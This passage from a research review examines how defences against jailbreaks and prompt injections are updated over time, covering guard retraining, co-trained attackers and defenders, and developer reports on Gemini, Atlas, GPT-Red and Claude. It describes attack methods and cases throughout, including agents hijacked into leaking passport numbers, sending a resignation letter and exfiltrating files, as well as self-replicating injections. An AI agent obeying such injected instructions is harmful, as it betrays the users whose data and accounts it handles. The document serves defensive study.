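LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, which may explain why removing one did more damage. The gap between LAT and ordinary safety training is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, but adversarial training clearly did better than both. Abbas and colleagues found a small improvement from LAT when they attacked with a direction computed from another model. However, the LAT model's own direction was the most effective attack on all three models. As with the image defences, testing with an attack computed for another network can therefore overstate robustness.

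### Updating a guard from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to block similar ones soon afterwards. Their best method uses a guard, a separate language model that checks each prompt before the main model answers. After observing a successful jailbreak, the developers update the guard as follows:

1. Another language model describes the jailbreak's strategy and writes new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The main experiments made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
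2. The developers fine-tune the guard on these prompts together with ordinary user prompts.
3. They adjust its threshold to keep the refusal rate close to that of the original system.

Peng and colleagues call the first step proliferation. It eases the shortage of captured examples that limits image defences, because a language model can often imitate a prompt after reading it once.

The experiments covered six jailbreak strategies, including requests written in code and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. Each strategy also had an unseen variant, such as a different code. After one example of each strategy, the updated guard reduced attack success by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on the variants, averaged over the three main models. A filter that searched for character patterns also did well on the original strategies, but its performance dropped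 much more than the guard's on the variants. Much of the guard's success came from proliferation, which generates new prompts similar to the observed examples. With the same observed examples, average attack success was about 12% without proliferation and 1.3% with the full set of generated prompts.

The variants keep the main idea of a strategy the guard has seen, so this test is more like enlarging an ℓp ball than switching from ℓ2 attacks to StAdv. The guard also learned about all the strategies at once, so the experiment did not measure whether one update erases what the guard learned from another. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design prompts to exploit it.

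The approach also requires that developers notice successful jailbreaks and that each one does little harm before the update arrives. If a single answer can cause serious damage, even a short grace period Δt is too long. This also applies to developers who retrain products already in use.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) stores written rules instead of retraining. After each task, a judge model reads what the AI agent did. If the agent caused harm, another step turns the failure into a rule that gives signs to look for and a suitable response. On later tasks, the system finds the three most relevant rules and any broader rules above them, and adds them all to the agent's instructions.

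The stored rules lowered the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, from 49.0% to 0.42% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also helped against attacks that revise their prompts after failures. One such attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded 98.0% of the time without a defence, 97.9% with the fixed guard Llama Guard 3, and 17.8% with the stored rules.

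The model's parameters never change, so adding a rule cannot erase earlier rules the way fine-tuning can erase earlier learning. But as the collection grows, the search may fail to find the rule a task needs. Le and colleagues began each benchmark with an empty collection, so their results do not show whether rules learned from jailbreaks remain useful after a long series of prompt injections.

### A detector that labels its own training data

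Developers may also need to update a detector when attacks change gradually. Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it afterward. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% about nine months later.

They then retrained the detector every week. Each version labelled the new week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels along with all the earlier data. People labelled only the first month's prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. A detector retrained with correct labels also caught 99.7%.

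This works when each week's attacks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. If it labels a completely new jailbreak as harmless, the next version learns that mistake. The quality of the first labels also matters. With only one week of labelled data, the detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate when retrained weekly on its own labels, compared with 98.0% without retraining.

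The retrained detector did poorly on two automated attacks that were absent from the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Both add machine-generated text to prompts, much of it unlike the jailbreaks that people write. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the detector caught only 10% for AutoDAN and 14% for GCG.

Piet and colleagues therefore added a slower check based on what a prompt does. It examines prompts that have led to a harmful answer, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the check reports a jailbreak. The check caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. On the main data set, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, so it was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar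 attacks.

The main data changes slowly partly because of how Piet and colleagues built it. To generate 3,000 of the jailbreaks, they sampled from 76 templates according to popularity on a website and paired each sample with a harmful request. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who can test prompts against the detector could change methods much faster than these templates gained and lost popularity.

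### Attackers and defenders that train together

Developers can also search for new attacks before anyone uses them. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) alternates between improving an attacker and training a defender against it. DARWIN does the same for a separate guard, and *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompt injection. All three produce a sequence of attacks, but they carry earlier training forward in different ways.

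| System | What the developers train | Starting point of each update | Attacks used in the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifelong Safety Alignment | The language model | The original model | Stored successful jailbreaks |
| DARWIN | A guard | The latest guard | New prompts from a growing pool of strategies |
| CODEL | Small added parts of the agent's model | The latest version | Newly found injections |

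Lifelong Safety Alignment uses a language model as the attacker, starting it with strategies from ten research papers. The attacker analyzes its failures, writes new prompts and trains on those that succeed. The defender then learns to refuse the successful prompts. To reduce forgetting, Wang and colleagues restart the defender's training from the original model each time. This is closer to retraining on all known attacks than to fine-tuning the latest model.

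The table gives attack success on 100 harmful requests kept out of training, with eight prompts for each request.

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 55% | Not reported | Not reported |
| After round 1 | 73% | 4% | Not reported |
| After round 2 | Not reported | 9% | 7% |

The first defender update greatly reduced the attacks' success rate. The second reduced it only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests, which is too small to be clear progress. The table does not include results for the final defender against the attacker from round 1, which would be the most direct test of forgetting. However, six known attacks never succeeded against the final defender, whereas one of them had succeeded 68.5% of the time against the original. Average performance on ordinary tasks barely changed, although accuracy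 on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%.

Wang and colleagues also tested their attackers on another group's model, which had been trained with a later form of latent adversarial training, a method that alters the model's activations during training. The attack success rate rose from 39% for the initial attacker to 60% after two rounds, although the attacker had not trained against this model. The model was therefore still vulnerable to many new jailbreaks.

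A defender that resists one attacker may still fail against a stronger one. Qi and colleagues tested the published defenders from Lifelong Safety Alignment with DARWIN's attacker, which succeeded on more than 92% of requests. This test was harder than the one with eight prompts because the attacker could make up to 60 queries and adjust its prompts based on the defenders' answers.

DARWIN's attacker keeps a pool of strategies that grows from 50 to 200. It gathers strategies from public sources, combines and modifies them, and keeps those that are new enough and work on a test model. When a prompt fails, the attacker adds another strategy on top, and it learns which sequences tend to succeed.

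The guard trains on disguised versions of both harmful and harmless requests. The harmless ones are essential because a guard could otherwise reach an attack success rate of zero by blocking every prompt. The full guard let through 80.0% of one set of harmless requests that sound suspicious. This fell to 59.0% when the harmless requests in training were not disguised, and to 25.0% when training included no harmless requests.

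Qi and colleagues kept some families of attack out of training. Attacks from these families succeeded 54% of the time against the guard at the 50-strategy stage and 26% of the time against the guard at the 200-strategy stage. The success rate was 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies, and 38% when the attacker continued to find strategies but received no feedback from the current guard. These comparisons suggest that a growing pool and feedback from the guard both help against attacks the guard has not seen.

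DARWIN also provides the clearest evidence on retention. Qi and colleagues tested guards from several stages against attackers from several stages. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better than earlier guards did. Old guards remained vulnerable to later attackers, and the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. The attacker keeps old strategies in its pool, so later training can include them again, which probably helps for the same reason as replay in the image experiments.

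CODEL addresses injections that take effect late. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful goal looked like part of the user's work and the agent took several normal steps before pursuing it. They did not change the goal, the position of the injected text or the tool. The attacks' success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against the guard TSGuard, and from 6.2% to 20.8% against the specially trained model Meta-SecAlign.

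CODEL's attacker searches for injections that succeed often and take effect late. The defender then trains by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for safety and for progress on the user's task. Following an injection loses the agent 8 points, while refusing it earns 2 and advancing the task earns another 1.2. If the agent refuses the injection but wastes the step, a 2.5-point penalty brings its total to −0.5, so it cannot earn a high reward by abandoning every task.

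With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CODEL lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the completion rate for tasks without an attack from 63.2% to 77.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attacks succeeded more often against CODEL than against Meta-SecAlign (5.1% versus 2.5%), but CODEL completed 81.9% of tasks without an attack, compared with 45.6% for Meta-SecAlign.

Training against a fixed set of attacks quickly stopped being useful. The attack success rate on that set fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and later to zero, but attacks on the resulting defender still succeeded 9.7% of the time in the main AgentDojo test, compared with 4.2% for the full method. Yang and colleagues also used two new sets of attacks that adapt to the defence under test. Attacks on CODEL succeeded 8.1% of the time on one set and 12.4% on the other, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign.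 Both sets build on AgentDojo, so they test new injections more than new kinds of task.

CODEL's results provide less evidence about forgetting. Attack success fell from 29.4% in the first of ten rounds to 3.2% in the last, but each figure measures the success of one round's attacks against that round's defender. The final defender could have lost resistance to some early attacks without changing these figures. Measuring retention requires a test like DARWIN's, in which later defenders face attackers from earlier rounds.

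### How attack success compares with robust accuracy

Attack success rate and robust accuracy have a similar purpose, but subtracting the first from 100% does not give the second. An image test compares the model's answer with a known label, while most tests of language models need a judge to decide whether the answer is harmful. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o to score each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success, so an answer scored 4 could contain explicitly prohibited material and still count as a failed attack.

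The same defender can appear strong or completely broken depending on how an attack's success is defined. Wang and colleagues tested their original defender with the Simple Adaptive Attack. A language model judge classified most attempts as failures, but the reported success rate, which came from a rule-based judge, was 100%. After two rounds of training, the reported rate was 38%.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker succeeds at least once on 34% of requests with 8 attempts and on 95% with 60. The judge's mistakes also accumulate, so a judge that wrongly reports harm in 2% of answers would, over 60 independent attempts, report a success on 70% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

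In image tests, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. In jailbreak tests, the judge may wrongly count a response as a jailbreak, so 100% minus the measured attack success rate is not always an upper bound on true robustness.

Peng and colleagues averaged attack success over six strategies, which resembles average accuracy over several image attacks. DARWIN's attacker can try different strategies on the same request and needs only one success, so its test is closer to measuring union accuracy. A 10% attack success rate would therefore be much stronger evidence of robustness in DARWIN's test than in an average over fixed prompts.

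Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable if the requests, judge and number of attempts stay the same. DARWIN's fall from 54% to 26% is good evidence that its later guard resisted the held-out attacks better, but it does not mean the guard has 74% robust accuracy in the sense used for CIFAR-10.

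## Reports from developers who retrain deployed models against new attacks

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic train their commercial models on simulated attacks, much as in the experiments with co-trained attackers and defenders. Most of their published results concern prompt injections against AI agents. Retraining usually reduced the attacks' success rate, but less so when the attacks adapted to the new model or came from outside the company. The developers have published little about how quickly they can update a model or whether each update preserves earlier robustness.

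### Gemini 2.5

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions:

1. They generated varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf.
2. They ran automated attackers on these conversations and collected many thousands of injections that worked.
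3. For each one, they generated a safe response that ignores the injection and completes the user's request. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning.

The developers then ran three automated attackers against Gemini 2.5 and let each adapt its injections to the new model. The table gives the share of test conversations in which an injection made the model send out the user's passport number, first for Gemini 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

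| Automated attacker | Email | Calendar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

After training, average attack success fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points that Shi and colleagues report as about 47%. A real attacker would choose TAP, which still worked in over half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones. TAP also needed fewer queries to find its best injection against the trained model than against Gemini 2.0.

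Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when the attacks were not adapted to it. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts with injections tuned against Gemini 2.0, using tools left out of the fine-tuning. These injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had used only this test.

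Gemini 2.5's developers report no noticeable loss of ordinary ability from training it on the injections. A version of the model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, level with other leading models at its launch. But they did not compare it with a copy trained without the injections, so a small loss is still possible.

The missing copy also makes the effect on robustness uncertain. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and models that follow instructions better can be easier to hijack. Shi and colleagues think this partly explains the smaller improvement against TAP and Actor Critic, which write their injections in ordinary language. If so, the training may have improved robustness more than the table shows.

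The report covers only one round of training, done while developing a new model, so it does not test forgetting. It also does not report how long the training took. The 1,799 older injections come closest to such a test, but Gemini 2.0 had almost no robustness to them for the update to erase. Shi and colleagues used the same three attack methods in training and testing, and they consider any protection against unknown attacks impossible to quantify.

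### The Atlas response loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send messages for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update released after a language model trained by reinforcement learning found a new class of prompt injections by testing attacks on a simulated copy of the agent. In one example, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss instead of writing an out-of-office reply.

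OpenAI then trained the agent's model against this attacker, giving priority to the attacks that still worked. It shipped the new model to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it. The company says it can also feed attacks by outsiders into the same loop. Continual robust training depends on this ability, but OpenAI gave no example of using it.

If OpenAI discovers an injection before anyone else, the grace period Δt can pass without harm, whereas an attack already in use does damage until OpenAI releases the new model. OpenAI did not publish the time between discovery and release. Atlas launched in October 2025 and the post appeared on 22 December, but OpenAI may have found the injection at any point before the update.

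OpenAI also gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, and did not say whether the training replayed older attacks. If the model stops resisting an older attack, giving priority to attacks that work could bring that attack back into training, as Croce and Hein's sampling rule could, but only if the automated attacker still tries it.

Soon after Atlas launched, several outside security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. Those demonstrations are evidence of the original weakness, but they do not measure the effect of the December update. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem, because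 it remains unclear what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

OpenAI does not expect the loop to eliminate prompt injection, which it compares to scams aimed at people. It writes that the problem "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and its stated aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI later built a much larger version of this attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and a varied group of defender models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and a defender earns one when it resists and completes its original task. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

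OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, mixed with ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of material out of that training:

- They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- They held out one data set from each area of use, such as web search.
- They held out software development with coding agents altogether.

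GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. All the attacks came from GPT-Red, so the tests cover stronger attacks and new tasks better than they cover new kinds of attacker.

Another test used an internal copy of a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents. GPT-Red had not trained on the competition's scenarios, but it could query each model and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model from GPT-5.3 onward and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

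Other tests checked whether GPT-Red could attack unfamiliar models. In the competition's scenarios, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human competitors, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about the same work. After practising on a simulation, it also hijacked a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. These results show that GPT-Red is a strong attacker, but not that training on its attacks protects a model against attacks from other sources. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training against the more successful of two automated attackers produced the less robust model.

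One experiment in the GPT-Red paper isolates the effect of self-play. Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5 model against fixed attackers, against fixed attackers that could query it, and against attackers that trained alongside it. Training against the last group made the model most robust to held-out direct injections, in which the user writes a message meant to override the developer's instructions.

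OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected and that it also tested for unnecessary refusals, but the post includes no scores for either.

### Robustness to older attacks

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on older attacks. After they corrected one grading error, the model resisted every human attack in the 2025 competition data. An early version of GPT-Red had also discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate a model's own reasoning. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

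These results are good news for users, but they are weak evidence about forgetting for the same reason as the Gemini result. GPT-5.1 had almost no robustness to fake chain-of-thought attacks, so later training had little to erase. A proper test would follow the intermediate models, which OpenAI had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI names GPT-5.2 as the first such model in its paper but GPT-5.3 in its post.

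The paper also compares attackers and defenders saved at different points of self-play. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against nearly every defender, so the attacker seems to have kept its old skills. This makes forgetting in the defender less likely, because a capable attacker can keep using old methods against it. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether GPT-5.6 also trained on stored attacks from earlier rounds.

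The most direct evidence that updated models keep their earlier defences comes from a routine test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's documentation, reports scores on known prompt injections that arrive through connected services such as email. Four successive models, from GPT-5.3 Instant to the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.998, 1.000, 0.998 and 1.000. The updates therefore did not damage this defence, although the attacks were easy for all four models to resist.

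OpenAI then retired the test because recent models had saturated it, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Although a saturated test can't measure further progress, it can still reveal forgetting, as tests on old attacks did in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. OpenAI says it does recheck new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

### Tests with attacks from outside the company

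Gray Swan, which runs public competitions for attacking AI agents, has turned some of the winning injections into a benchmark. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes the results Anthropic published for its own and its rivals' models. OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Published by | Earlier model | Later model |
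| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with the full version of GPT-Red, but on this benchmark the model barely improved on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had reported six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 than for its best model of four months earlier, but that result was for direct injections. Gray Swan's attacks are indirect, meaning they arrive in material the agent reads.

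OpenAI's own tests also gave very different results for the two kinds of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and 3.77% of its indirect ones. The indirect rate is close to the 3.1% success rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark, so much of the difference between "below 4%" and 20% comes from giving the attacker 15 attempts.

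The ranking of OpenAI's models reverses between its indirect tests and the Gray Swan benchmark, and the number of attempts cannot explain why. In the indirect tests, the smaller models Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol, with failure rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. On the Gray Swan benchmark they did much worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. The smaller models may have learned to resist the attacks GPT-Red tends to write without learning to resist injections in general. A low failure rate against GPT-Red did not predict which model would best resist attacks written by people.

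GPT-6 Astra's result is more encouraging. OpenAI continued the GPT-Red training for this model, and failures on the outside benchmark fell to about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On OpenAI's own indirect tests, the failure rate fell further, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

OpenAI's version of the benchmark contains 1,810 fixed attacks, so it cannot measure robustness to an attacker who adapts to the model. The Gemini results suggest how large the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks can be. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one company's publication and 27.0% in the other's, so the attacks or settings must have differed, and Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. The test is also only partly independent, because Gray Swan supplied the attacks but the developers published the results.

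### Several safeguards at once

Developers usually compare one commercial model with the next, whereas researchers running a controlled experiment can train the same network with and without a method. Successive commercial models differ in size, data and ability as well as in their training against attacks, and the software around them changes too. In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI writes that it strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with each launch, and that for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that examine the model's internal activations. A fall in successful attacks on the whole product could come from any of these changes.

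Google DeepMind separated two of them. Its "Warning" defence adds an instruction, after the retrieved material, not to reveal private information. Against TAP in the calendar task, attack success was:

| | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The added instruction was far more effective than retraining here, and it requires no training. Shi and colleagues caution that it probably suits this simple test unusually well, and it could also stop the agent from sharing users' data when they want it to.

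Anthropic trains its Claude models by reinforcement learning on prompt injections in simulated web pages and adds classifiers that scan incoming content, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. VentureBeat reports that in a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of injection attempts succeeded without the extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives success rates of 3.7% without safeguards and zero with them. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 in the browser (0.93%) but a higher one on the Gray Swan benchmark (5.9% within 15 attempts).

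Tests of a model can also miss weaknesses in the product built on it. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor used a hidden prompt injection to steal confidential files. VentureBeat reports that the attack worked with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The attack sent the files through a connection that the product's restrictions allowed, so the developers could have blocked it without retraining the model.

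Other safeguards matter most when retraining is slow. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another through emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI had seen this only in simulation, and its response is to train future models against it. Until such a model is available, companies can limit which agents may write files or send messages.

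### What developers publish

Some of this evidence can come only from developers. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. That is far beyond the computing budget of the academic experiments. Reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind show that adversarial training is feasible for large commercial models and leaves them useful enough to sell.

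But developers also choose which tests to run and which results to release. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connected services. A competitor later published GPT-5.5's result on the Gray Swan benchmark, 20.8%. Developers have good reason to withhold working attacks, because criminals could copy them, but that reason does not apply to success rates, test conditions or the time an update took.

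The developers' reports on Gemini, Atlas and GPT-Red also give no rate of successful attacks by real attackers, before or after retraining. This rate would be difficult to measure, because a developer cannot count the injections it fails to notice. Tests with simulated attacks can overstate or understate the danger to users. OpenAI's tests of the model alone overstate it because they leave out the surrounding safeguards, but an attacker outside the company may use a method that GPT-Red has never tried.
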